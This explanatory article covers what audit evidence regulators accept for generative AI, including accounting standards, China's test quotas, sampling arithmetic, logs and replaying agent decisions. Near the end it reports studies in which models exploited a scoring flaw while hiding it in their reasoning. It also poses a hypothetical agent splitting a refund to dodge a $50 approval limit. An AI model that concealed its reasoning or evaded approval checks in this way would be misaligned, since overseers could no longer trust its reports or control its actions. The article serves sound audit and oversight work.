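# What evidence regulators accept as an adequate audit of generative AI systems

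## What does adequate audit evidence mean for generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content, usually with a large model trained on broad data. Regulators increasingly ask organisations that build or use it to prove that a system is safe, fair or reliable enough for its job. Organisations usually do this through an audit, which is a systematic examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria that ends in a judgement. Audit evidence is the basis for that judgement, such as documents, test results, records and observations.

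The hard part is deciding how much evidence is enough. A US federal advisory committee complained in 2023 that new rules were demanding audits "without clear guidance accompanying them", and *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), endorses the complaint. Most of the terms come from accounting, which has the most developed vocabulary for the problem, but accountants' answers apply only partly to AI.

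### The four parts of an audit

A bank might claim to its regulator that the chatbot on its website gives customers correct information about fees.

The auditor then needs a criterion for judging the claim. "Correct" might mean that each answer matches the published fee schedule, that it mentions the waiver for students, or that the chatbot declines to guess when the schedule has no entry. The criterion also needs a tolerance for errors. Suppose the auditor asks 500 fee questions and the chatbot gets 490 right. Sampling error aside, 98% is a pass if the bank promised 95% but a failure if it promised 99%.

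The evidence is the 500 answers, the fee schedule, transcripts of real conversations, customer complaints, and the bank's record of who checks the chatbot after a price change. The auditor judges whether this evidence supports the claim under the criterion.

The verdict on a claim can be yes, no or undecidable. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) adapts the same chain of claim, criteria, evidence and verdict to agents, which are generative AI systems that take actions as well as produce content. In that scheme, a claim stays undecidable while required evidence is missing. If the bank kept no transcripts from June and cannot tell which version of the chatbot was running then, no auditor can determine whether the claim was true that month.

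Poor criteria can undermine an audit at least as easily as poor evidence. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) cites critiques that formal audit reports under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, can stay weak when nobody has properly specified the criteria, the relevance of the evidence or the tests for systemic risk. Commenters to NTIA disagreed about whether independent audits of AI were possible before people had agreed on criteria. Some warned of "audit-washing", in which a company passes an audit by choosing weak criteria. NTIA's own modest minimum was that an audit should be able to validate claims about a system's performance, its limitations and the controls around it, and the bank's claim about fees is one such claim.

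### Sufficient and appropriate

Two accounting standards define what evidence an auditor must gather. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues ISA 500, which countries adopt in their own versions. New Zealand's version is *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), issued by its External Reporting Board (XRB). In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of listed companies, issues *AS 1105*. Both standards require "sufficient appropriate audit evidence", where sufficiency is the quantity of evidence and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability.

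Higher risk calls for more evidence, and better evidence reduces the need for corroboration. But under the PCAOB's standard, more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate" for poor quality. (The XRB's text uses the slightly softer "may not".) So if the bank tests its chatbot on 10,000 questions and has a copy of the same model mark the answers, increasing the test to 100,000 questions does little to reassure anyone who doubted the marking.

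Under the American standard, the relevance of evidence depends on how directly a procedure tests the claim, when the auditor carries it out, and how finely it divides what is being tested. A high score by the chatbot on a general test of financial knowledge is indirect evidence about whether it states one bank's fees correctly. A test in March is poor evidence about a version introduced in June. An average over all accounts can hide that the chatbot is wrong about student accounts nearly every time.

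The reliability of evidence depends on where it came from. The PCAOB ranks knowledgeable independent sources above purely internal ones, and evidence that auditors obtain themselves above evidence that reaches them indirectly. Auditors can use information that the company produces, but they must test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. Interviews with staff are never enough on their own to show that a control works. An auditor who types questions into a bank's chatbot therefore has more reliable evidence than one who gets a spreadsheet of its answers from the bank, and much more reliable evidence than one who has only a manager's assurance that the answers are fine.

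Neither standard sets a numerical threshold for sufficient evidence. Under the XRB's standard, whether the auditor has enough evidence "is a matter of professional judgement", and the aim is to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to "an acceptably low level". Accountants can work with this because a financial reporting framework supplies the criterion and the profession shares habits about what is enough. AI auditors have much less of either. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts financial auditing, which has settled tools, metrics and expertise, with AI auditing, which is still developing its own.

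Both standards are also limited to financial reporting. ISA 500 covers audits of financial statements, and the American standard also covers audits of a company's internal controls over financial reporting. Neither is binding on someone who audits a chatbot's answers to customers. The IAASB has a separate standard, ISAE 3000, for assurance on other subjects, and proposals for AI audits such as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cite it. ISA 500 is under revision. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed a new definition of audit evidence and stricter requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability, with comments due by 15 December. It chose principles over technology-specific rules, so the revision is unlikely to set a threshold for AI. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027.

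### When the accounts depend on AI

Financial auditors already encounter generative AI because their clients use it to produce the figures. When a company uses conventional software to sort supplier invoices into accounts, the program applies a fixed rule to every invoice, so the auditor can check the rule and the controls over changes to it. An AI system has no such rule to check. Accounting Today's *Auditors, management prepare for AI impact on financial data* points out that the system may be unable to explain why it put an invoice in a particular account.

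In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body of US accountants, issued a practice aid, *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that it advises auditors to establish early how far a company relies on AI, either directly in its accounting or indirectly through other parts of the business. The auditor then considers the risks of bad data, model faults, hallucinations (fluent output that is false), decisions nobody can explain, and bias. Data matters more than it did with older automation. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*, lists accuracy, completeness, diversity, quality, relevance and volume as the data properties that affect a system's reliability. The audit team may also need data skills and outside specialists.

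Under the two tests, the auditor of the invoices has to examine the data and the model behind the output before treating the output as reliable. The aid's second section covers the auditors' own AI tools. The partner in charge must understand these tools and confirm that the firm has approved them, and the auditor stays responsible for the opinion.

The AICPA intends to add detailed guidance on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI, Bacudo reports, but has not yet done so. Until then, auditors are applying general standards. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, likewise describes AI in auditing as largely governed by "existing legacy standards".

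### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence about an AI system comes in five broad kinds: documents, tests, operating records, independent examination and outcomes in use. Each kind proves different things, and much confusion arises when people use one to prove something that only another can.

Documents include design descriptions, risk assessments, policies and written instructions to the model. They can prove that someone considered a risk and assigned responsibility for it, but not that the system behaves as described. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that an audit under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, checks whether management processes exist. The bank could be certified under that standard and still quote the wrong overdraft fee. Documents are also often incomplete. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to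 regard record-keeping as slow and optional.

A test shows how one version of a system responded to a particular set of inputs. For the fee claim, this is the most direct evidence available before launch, but the conclusions it supports depend on how the tester chose the questions. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors may select items because they look suspicious or error-prone, but may not project the results onto the rest. The same logic applies to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. If a red team tricks the chatbot into thirty false answers, it has proved that the chatbot can fail but learned almost nothing about how often an ordinary customer gets a wrong fee.

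Operating records, such as transcripts and action logs, show what the system did with real customers, but they may be incomplete. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for giving AI agents a legal framework, notes that an unlogged action leaves no gap in the chain of records, so an intact log can still be missing actions. Even a complete transcript doesn't show whether the $12 fee a chatbot quoted was correct, so an auditor has to check it against the fee schedule.

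Independent examination uses the same documents and the same sorts of tests as the other evidence in the list, but it gives people a reason to believe them. Verma and colleagues write that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. They give the example of an outside audit by the news organisation ProPublica, which revealed racial bias against defendants of colour in COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending.

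Auditors can also be independent to different degrees. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an audit on three scales: who controls the auditor (P), whether the auditor runs on the same underlying technology as the system under audit (S), and how well the evidence resists tampering (E). The overall grade is min(P, S, E), the lowest of the three. If a fully independent firm uses a model to check invoices drafted by a model of the same family, the audit scores zero, however good its evidence. The minimum seems better than an average, because an average would let a strong score on one scale offset a fatal weakness on another.

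Outcomes in use are complaints, refunds, corrections and injuries. They are the most direct evidence of whether customers were harmed, but they arrive late, and if auditors wait for them, harm can spread before anyone fixes the fault. They are also incomplete, since a customer who pays a wrong fee may never notice.

Different kinds of evidence are strongest in combination. According to the XRB's text, consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items considered individually. When sources conflict, the auditor must work out how to resolve the conflict. For example, if the chatbot scores 98% in tests but fee refunds have doubled since its launch, the auditor needs to investigate why.

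### Why generative AI strains older methods

Auditors are used to processes that give the same result each time. Accounting Today notes that a generative model can give very different outputs to the same prompt, so one correct answer about the overdraft fee does not guarantee that the next will be correct. This weakens reperformance, a standard audit procedure in which the auditor repeats a step and compares the results. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' industry body, warned that generative AI's output might be neither factual nor replicable, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Generative AI Poses New Financial Reporting Hazards for Auditors* (2024).

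The tasks are open-ended as well. A payroll program accepts a limited set of inputs, while customers can type anything into a chatbot, including questions about a dead parent's account or a fee at another bank. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) conclude in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* that the nearly limitless range of outputs makes it infeasible to protect against every risk in advance. Any test set therefore covers only some of the possible cases, and somebody has to justify how those cases were chosen.

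The bank's chatbot probably runs on a foundation model, a large general model built by another company and adapted by many businesses. For this arrangement, Mökander and colleagues propose three layers of audit: a governance audit of the company that develops the model, a model audit before release, and application audits of the products built on top. The division is sensible, but the bank controls only the last layer. It may not see the training data, and the supplier can change the model after the bank has finished testing. Accountants have a partial precedent in SOC reports, for which they examine a supplier's controls so that its customers can rely on them. Bacudo writes that the AICPA has issued guidance on how a supplier's use of AI may affect those reports. Even a good report on the supplier would not show that the chatbot states this bank's fees correctly.

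An audit of an agent must also cover its actions. If the chatbot can refund a fee as well as describe it, the auditor has to establish whether it had authority to issue the refund and whether the money went to the right account, and a well-worded reply proves neither. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* puts an agent's own account of what it did at the bottom of its scale of evidence, even though such accounts are easy to obtain and read.

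### When regulators ask, and with what force

The evidence available to regulators depends on when they step in. Some approve a product before sale. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, providers (the organisations that develop systems and place them on the market) must show through a conformity assessment that high-risk systems meet the legal requirements. At that stage there are documents and tests but no record of ordinary use. Other regulators, such as bank supervisors, oversee a firm continuously. They can request transcripts and complaint figures over time, and can ask what the firm did about last year's errors. Courts and consumer-protection authorities often act after harm, such as a customer losing money, and try to establish what the firm knew. At that point, failing to have kept records may hurt the firm most.

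The texts that describe evidence also differ in legal force.

| Type of source | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, and rules made under it | Authorities can enforce it directly | The EU's AI Act |
| Recognised standard | Binds, or offers an accepted route to compliance, where a law or regulator adopts it | The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence |
| Guidance | Recommends, or indicates what a regulator will consider | The AICPA's practice aid |
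| Discussion paper, consultation draft or research | None | The IAASB's proposed revision of ISA 500 |

The same text can have different legal force in different jurisdictions. New Zealand's version of ISA 500 is secondary legislation, while the IAASB's international text has no legal force until a country adopts it. The PCAOB's rules on audit evidence, including the latest amendments (Federal Register, 2024), apply to every audit under its standards. A regulator's recommendation also carries more weight than a professional body's. The Journal of Accountancy calls another of the AICPA's practice aids "nonauthoritative".

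Guidance can also leave out generative AI altogether. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that the 2026 revision of the main guidance on model risk management, the practices banks use to test, approve and monitor their models, excludes generative and agentic AI. The most detailed texts are often the least binding. Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for" automatic logging, while *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* provides a worksheet for deciding whether a particular claim about an agent has enough evidence behind it, but no one is obliged to use it.

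## How many tests are enough, and does any regulator set a number?

China's standards for generative AI set numbers for how many questions a provider should put to its service, what share of the answers must be acceptable, and how often the service may refuse to answer. The EU's AI Act asks for "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness without giving a number, as Paul and Nandy point out in *Governance-as-Code* (2026). The Chinese figures give an auditor something definite to check, but meeting them proves less than a reader might assume.

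### China's numbers

In February 2024 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003. Its successor is a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. The new standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and remains in force as of December 2026. The main figures barely changed between the two.

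| What the tester checks | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items, 96% clean | The same, for each type of data (text, images, audio, video) |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of all data, 98% clean | The same, for each type of data |
| Bank of questions that might draw out harmful content | At least 2,000 questions | The same, covering every type of output and every language offered |
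| Answers, by hand | At least 1,000 questions from the bank, 90% clean | The same |
| Answers, by software | At least 1,000 questions by keyword and 1,000 by classifier, each 90% clean | At least 1,000 questions by keyword, classifier or similar, 90% clean |
| Questions the service should refuse | Bank of 500, at least 300 tested, at least 95% refused | The same |
| Questions the service should answer | Bank of 500, at least 300 tested, at most 5% refused | The same |

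"Clean" means free of all 31 risks listed in both texts. The list starts with political offences, such as inciting people to subvert state power, then covers discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and harms to individuals such as invasion of privacy.

The two refusal tests balance each other. A chatbot that refused every question would pass the first but fail the second, which must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Euronews (2024) reported that popular Chinese chatbots were declining questions on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, a linguistics blog post, interprets the 5% cap as an attempt to make chatbots seem less closed to political questions.

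These figures don't all have the same legal force. The prefix GB/T marks a recommended national standard, while mandatory standards use GB alone. The main body of the 2025 text contains the 90% pass rate for answers and a ban on any data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The other figures in the table come from an appendix that the Chinese original, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), labels as informative, so they are provided for reference.

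But the standard supports a mandatory filing procedure. Under interim measures of 2023, a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 services filed by the end of October, plus 955 applications that use a filed model and have registered with local offices. A provider that departs from the recommended figures still has to satisfy the officials who handle its filing.

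TC260 allows the provider to run the assessment itself, which seems to be the usual practice, or hire an outside agency. If the provider tests in-house, at least three people must sign the report: the company's legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. The 2025 standard has no such clause. CAC officials also question models themselves, Euronews reported in July 2024, citing the Financial Times.

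The published minimum may not have been enough in practice. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, 10 to 35 times the minimum, as well as 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse (quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*). The report relies on unnamed sources, and it is more than two years old, so current practice may differ.

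All the pass marks concern harmful content and refusals. For ordinary accuracy, the State Administration for Market Regulation asks only that providers take "technical measures" to reduce errors. Only 40 of the 2,000 questions have to address the one part of the risk list that covers inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

### What a given number of tests proves

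If a service fails each question independently with probability p, the chance of n answers in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures in n questions can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this result less than 5% likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

So 300 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean tests, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 470 tests to support a 1% bound.

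When there are more failures, the usual tool is a confidence interval. With 900 clean answers out of 1,000, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 88% to 92%.

This is exactly the Chinese pass mark, so a service can pass with a true rate below 90%. If the test questions are independent draws, a service with a true rate of 89% will pass about one time in six. A regulator that wanted 95% confidence in a true rate of at least 90% would have to require about 916 clean answers. Neither Chinese text requires a margin for sampling error or limits how many samples a provider may draw before reporting one of them.

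The 90% is also an average over all 31 risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, one political or discrimination risk may account for only 50. A service could get all 50 wrong and still score 97.5% on the full bank. Scoring each risk separately would expose this, but the samples would be small. Even if all 50 answers were clean, the true failure rate could still be about 6%, and with only 20 clean answers it could be about 14%.

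What matters for precision is the number of items tested, and the share of the total hardly matters. The hand check of 4,000 training items pins down the clean rate to within about 0.6 points whether the provider has a million documents or a billion. (The pass mark is another matter, since 4% of a billion documents is 40 million.)

Paul and Nandy seem to misjudge how many answers need review, or at least leave it unclear. They examined a financial advisory chatbot that gave 12,000 answers a day, of which staff reviewed 50. Their software flagged this 0.4% sample as far too small to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. If "detect" means finding at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 random answers would be enough, and 50 already give a 92% chance. If it means estimating the rate of bad answers to within five percentage points, whatever that rate is, about 385 are needed.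 The paper doesn't give the required sample size, so readers can't tell how far short the operator fell.

### What breaks the arithmetic

The formulas assume that the test questions are a random sample of the questions people will ask, but test writers rarely aim for that. The Chinese question banks concentrate on ways to elicit prohibited content, so a model that scores 90% probably gives harmful answers to far fewer than one in ten everyday questions, though the test cannot measure the actual rate.

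When testers attack a system, the result also depends on their skill and tools. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people try to provoke failures in AI shopping assistants, both with and without help from other AI systems. Their attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time on average without help and 14.2% with it. If a provider reported the 4.0%, the figure would be accurate for those testers and that method, but a regulator could not compare it with a rival's 10% unless the rival's testers had worked in the same way.

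Correlated questions make a test less informative than its size suggests. Suppose a tester writes 100 questions and has a model reword them to make ten versions of each. If the service gets one version wrong, it will probably get several of the others wrong too. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 questions provide about as much information as 180 independent ones. A score of 90% then has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%.

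A chatbot can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The advisory chatbot that Paul and Nandy examined ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds randomness to the choice of words. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in 20, it will pass a single trial 95% of the time and ten trials in a row about 60% of the time. Repeating questions helps find this instability, but the repeats are correlated, so 100 questions asked ten times each are not equivalent to 1,000 independent tests. If a provider runs the whole test five times and reports the best score, the interval is meaningless.

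Public test sets have a different weakness. The model may have seen the questions during training, so a high score may reflect memory. The same can happen with a private test if the developer uses it to improve the model. The State Administration for Market Regulation suggests something close to this as one way to make a model safer. Providers would build a bank of questions that trigger risky outputs, use it to optimise the model, and then test again. The regulator recommends updating the bank for the 90% test every month, which should help, but it does not require providers to keep the two banks separate.

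### When the grader is wrong

A person or a program has to decide whether each answer is clean. The Chinese training-data check covers at least 10% of all the data, which is too much for people to review, so software has to do it. With a sample that large, there is almost no sampling error, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about whether the software judges correctly.

A tester can correct for a grader's mistakes by first measuring them on a smaller set of answers that experts have marked carefully. Two rates matter. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the grader catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The flagged share is then

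flagged = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × false alarms

and rearranging gives

true = (flagged − false alarms) / (sensitivity − false alarms).

Suppose an AI grader flags 100 of a service's 1,000 answers as bad, a failure rate that would barely pass in China. Measured against the experts' marks, the grader catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The corrected failure rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%, which is lower than the raw rate of 10%. About 67 answers were bad, and the grader caught 53 of them. The other 47 flags were false alarms.

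If a different grader raised the same 100 flags but caught only 60% of bad answers and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones, the corrected failure rate would be 15%, and the service should not have passed.

The corrected failure rate is also uncertain. If the first grader's false-alarm rate is 3% rather than 5%, its corrected failure rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%, and telling 3% from 5% takes several hundred answers that experts have marked as good. Grader error also raises the upper bound given by the rule of three. If a grader misses one bad answer in five, the upper bound after 300 tests without a flag is 1.25% instead of 1%.

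Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily fix this. In the study by Park and colleagues, an AI "Detector" suggested possible failures and the auditors made the final decision, but they frequently accepted its assessments with little modification. When reviewers see the AI's verdict first, their agreement is weak evidence that the verdict was right. A better check is to have people grade a random sample without seeing the AI's verdicts.

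### When old results go stale

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, settings, filters and documents. If any of them changes, the old result is good evidence only to the extent that the change could not have affected the answers.

A new model or a new sentence in the system's standing instructions can change any answer, so the tester should rerun every test after either change. Many chatbots also look up passages in a store of documents before answering, and it is harder to judge how much to retest when those documents change. If a bank updates its fee schedule, the tester needs to rerun the questions about fees. But adding documents can also change which passages the system retrieves for unrelated questions, so it is sensible to retest a sample of those too.

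The best published example of a system getting worse between audits is an advisory chatbot that Paul and Nandy studied, which drew on 84,000 documents. Its operator had people audit it every quarter but rebuilt the document store between audits without any new assessment. Over six weeks and three rebuilds, its hallucination rate on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the model itself had not changed. If users' questions resembled the test questions, false answers rose from about 380 a day to about 850.

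The first figure, 3.2%, is 16 of the 500 questions, but the second, 7.1%, is 35.5. If each answer is either right or wrong, one run can give 7.0% or 7.2% but not 7.1%. The paper does not explain this. The second figure may be an average of two runs, include half marks, or leave out a few questions (35 errors in 493 answers is also 7.1%). An auditor would want the result for each question before relying on the decimal.

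Whichever of these explanations is right, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% intervals are about 2.0% to 5.1% at the start and 5.2% to 9.7% at the end. The document store may not have been the only cause. The same operator edited the chatbot's prompt template three times over eight weeks, also without a compliance review, and the paper does not report whether those edits fell between the two measurements.

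Paul and Nandy's remedy is to trigger retests and reviews automatically. Their software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the files in the document store, and compares it with the one from the last assessment. It detected the first rebuild. It also checks for changed prompts, changed model adapters, shifts in the pattern of outputs and new capabilities. Depending on the signal, the operator must carry out an automatic retest within four hours, a manual review within 48 hours, or a full reassessment.

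This seems right but incomplete. A hash changes just as much for a corrected typo as for a thousand new documents, so someone still has to run the test. On a 500-question test, a rise from 16 errors to 22 would be well within chance, so the operator could easily miss a real increase in the error rate from 3.2% to 4.4%.

The Chinese standard requires providers to organise a new assessment after "important" updates and upgrades to the model, but it doesn't define "important" or mention document stores. Paul and Nandy see a similar gap in the EU's trigger for a new assessment, a "substantial modification", which the rebuilds did not clearly meet.

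### The case for and against fixed pass marks

The best argument for a fixed pass mark is that everyone knows it in advance. A provider can plan for 1,000 questions and a 90% target, and an official can reject a service that scores 85% without first arguing about what "appropriate" means. A fixed mark also makes audit-washing harder, since the provider cannot pick a criterion it already meets.

Comparability is a weaker argument than it looks, at least in the Chinese version, because each provider builds its own question bank and may do its own grading. If one service scores 93% and another 91%, the second may have faced harder questions. The scores would be comparable if every service were given the same secret test and graded by the same grader. The standard doesn't provide for such a test, though the CAC's own questioning of models may partly serve that purpose.

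When a product must score 90% on a known list of risks to reach the market, developers have a strong incentive to train for that list and little incentive to look for other risks. Frequently changing the questions reduces this problem but makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

The objection I find hardest to answer on the regulator's behalf is that no single mark suits every use.

A 10% failure rate might be tolerable for a tool that writes birthday poems but would be alarming for one that answers questions about drug doses. The 2025 standard partly accounts for this by requiring protective measures "appropriate to the level of risk" for medical information, psychological counselling, financial information and critical infrastructure. The EU uses similar wording.

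China is preparing separate AI safety standards for finance, education, health and emergency management, according to Zhu (2026), in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*, and the US medical-device regulator has its own evaluation proposals. China has also approved work on a mandatory standard for agents that serve the public. Yi (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, explains that the risk has spread from what systems write to what they do, and that the standard should turn broad safety limits into requirements a tester can check. The announcement gives no figures. A 90% pass rate would be hard to carry over to agents, because one wrong payment can do more harm than a hundred wrong sentences.

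Paul and Nandy propose a compromise in which the provider declares its own threshold and must justify it. The threshold is the higher of two numbers: a floor for the field, taken from a published benchmark or an official standard, and the provider's claimed performance minus a declared tolerance. If a provider claims 96% and declares a tolerance of two percentage points, and the field's floor is 92%, the threshold is 94%. The software records all three inputs and their sources, so an assessor can dispute them.

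This approach adapts to the use and still commits the provider to a number. But a provider can lower its threshold by claiming less, and then only the floor protects the public, provided somebody has set a credible one. The check also compares the measured score with the threshold without allowing for sampling error. A provider with a 94% threshold would pass with a score of 940 out of 1,000, although its true rate could easily be 93%.

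## What records let an auditor reconstruct what a system did?

An auditor investigating a disputed refund needs to know what happened in that one case, perhaps months earlier. Tests estimate how often a system fails, so the auditor has to work from whatever the system recorded at the time.

### What to store

To reconstruct one output, an auditor needs the user's input, any documents the system retrieved, the model version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the settings, every tool call with its result, the output, and the name of anyone who approved or acted on it.

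An auditor needs the full input, including earlier messages in the conversation, to judge whether the system correctly answered the question it was asked. The auditor also needs the text of any documents the system retrieved. If a chatbot misstates a refund policy, for example, that text shows whether the model misread the policy or was given an old version. A link to the policy doesn't help if someone has edited the page since.

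If the model version or system prompt is missing, an auditor can't tell which test results apply to the output, or whether a later update has already fixed the fault. Settings matter because some of them, such as temperature, add randomness. The advisory chatbot that Paul and Nandy examined did not log its temperature for each request, so two identical questions could get contradictory advice with no audit trail to distinguish them. Even with the temperature logged, an auditor would have learned only that chance might explain the contradiction, since both answers could have come from the same setting.

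A log that records a tool call without its result shows what the agent tried to do but not what happened. If an agent requests a refund, gets no reply and tries again, the auditor can't tell whether the customer received the money twice. Without the agent's output, the auditor has only the customer's and the bank's accounts of what the agent promised. If the approver's name is missing, the auditor can't ask that person what they saw before approving.

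Even all of this may not be enough when people and AI share the work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible, what someone had delegated, and whether anyone really exercised oversight. That seems right as a point about evidence, because a log entry that reads "approved by user 417" doesn't show whether user 417 looked at the account first.

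### A disputed refund

Suppose a bank's AI agent can refund fees. The policy allows one refund per customer per year, and staff must approve any payment over $50. On 4 March a customer asks for a refund of two $35 overdraft fees, and the agent refunds both. In October the bank takes back the second $35 and she complains. An auditor has to work out what the agent did and whether it had the authority to do it.

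| Step | Record | Question it answers | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Her messages, the time, her login | Who asked, and for what? | The account holder asked for both fees |
| 2. Setup | Model version, system prompt, settings | Which system decided, under what instructions? | The prompt included the $50 limit |
| 3. Retrieval | The policy text the agent received | Which rule did it have? | February's policy, which allowed two refunds a year |
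| 4. Account lookup | The query and its result | What facts did it have? | Two fees, no earlier refunds |
| 5. Approval | Any request to staff, and the reply | Did a person agree? | No request |
| 6. Payment | Each refund call and the payment system's reply | How much money moved, and where? | Two payments of $35 to her account |
| 7. Reply | The exact message | What did the bank tell her? | "I have refunded both fees" |
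| 8. Reversal | The employee's name, the time, the reason | Who took the money back, and why? | An employee, citing the current policy |

This settles most of the dispute. The agent paid the right person the amount it had told her, but it relied on a policy that the bank had replaced but failed to remove from its document store.

The approval is harder to check. Each payment was under $50, so neither looks wrong alone, but together they came to $70. To know that the payments should be combined, the auditor needs an identifier that links both to the same request. Paul and Nandy include such a link among their seven checks on audit logs.

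### Rerunning the decision

The records don't show why the agent made two payments. The agent may have paid each fee separately, or it may have split the $70 to stay under the approval limit.

The auditor can replay the decision by running the same model again on the recorded inputs. The test setup supplies the recorded tool results, so no real money moves. One rerun proves little, because the model may choose differently each time. Even with identical settings, a hosted model's calculations can vary slightly depending on what other requests its servers are handling. But 100 reruns would show whether the split was typical or a fluke.

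The auditor can also change one thing at a time. Suppose the agent splits the refund in 95 of 100 runs with the $50 limit. If it still does so in 93 of 100 runs with a $500 limit, the limit probably made little difference. If the figure drops to 10 of 100, the limit was probably the reason. This is evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but it can't prove why the agent split the refund on 4 March.

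If the foundation model's owner has withdrawn the version named in the log, nobody at the bank can rerun step 2. The bank's stored text survives, so the auditor can still establish who asked, which policy the agent read and where the money went. But the auditor can't check whether the split was typical or test a different limit, and a newer model's behaviour is poor evidence of how the old one behaved.

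The bank can prevent this only by acting before the model is withdrawn. It could negotiate access to archived versions, use a model whose weights it can download and keep, or rerun disputed cases. It also needs to log the exact model version. If the log has only a product name and the supplier updates the model behind that name, an auditor can't tell from the log which version was used, even while the product is still on sale.

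### What a model's own explanation is worth

A replay shows what a system does with given inputs, but it doesn't explain why. An audit can often do without that explanation. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation against a standard, whether or not the system is explainable. The auditor of the refund wouldn't need to know why the agent acted as it did to establish that nobody approved the $70.

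The easiest explanation to obtain is the model's own. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the agent's log might contain the sentence "There are two fees, so I will issue two refunds". Experiments from 2025 suggest that such reasoning is poor evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings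 they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The 25% figure gives a rough idea of how little an auditor learns when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention the approval limit. If an auditor starts with a 20% estimate that the limit influenced the agent, and an influenced agent leaves out the limit 75% of the time while an uninfluenced one always does, the estimate falls only to (0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80), or about 16%. Reasoning that included "the limit is $50, so I will send two payments" would be strong evidence that the limit influenced the agent.

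Failures also occur without planted hints, though much less often in better models. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin et al. (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and offered a plausible argument each time. The rate of these unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet does badly on the test with planted hints and very well on this one, so an auditor can't look up a single number for a model's faithfulness.

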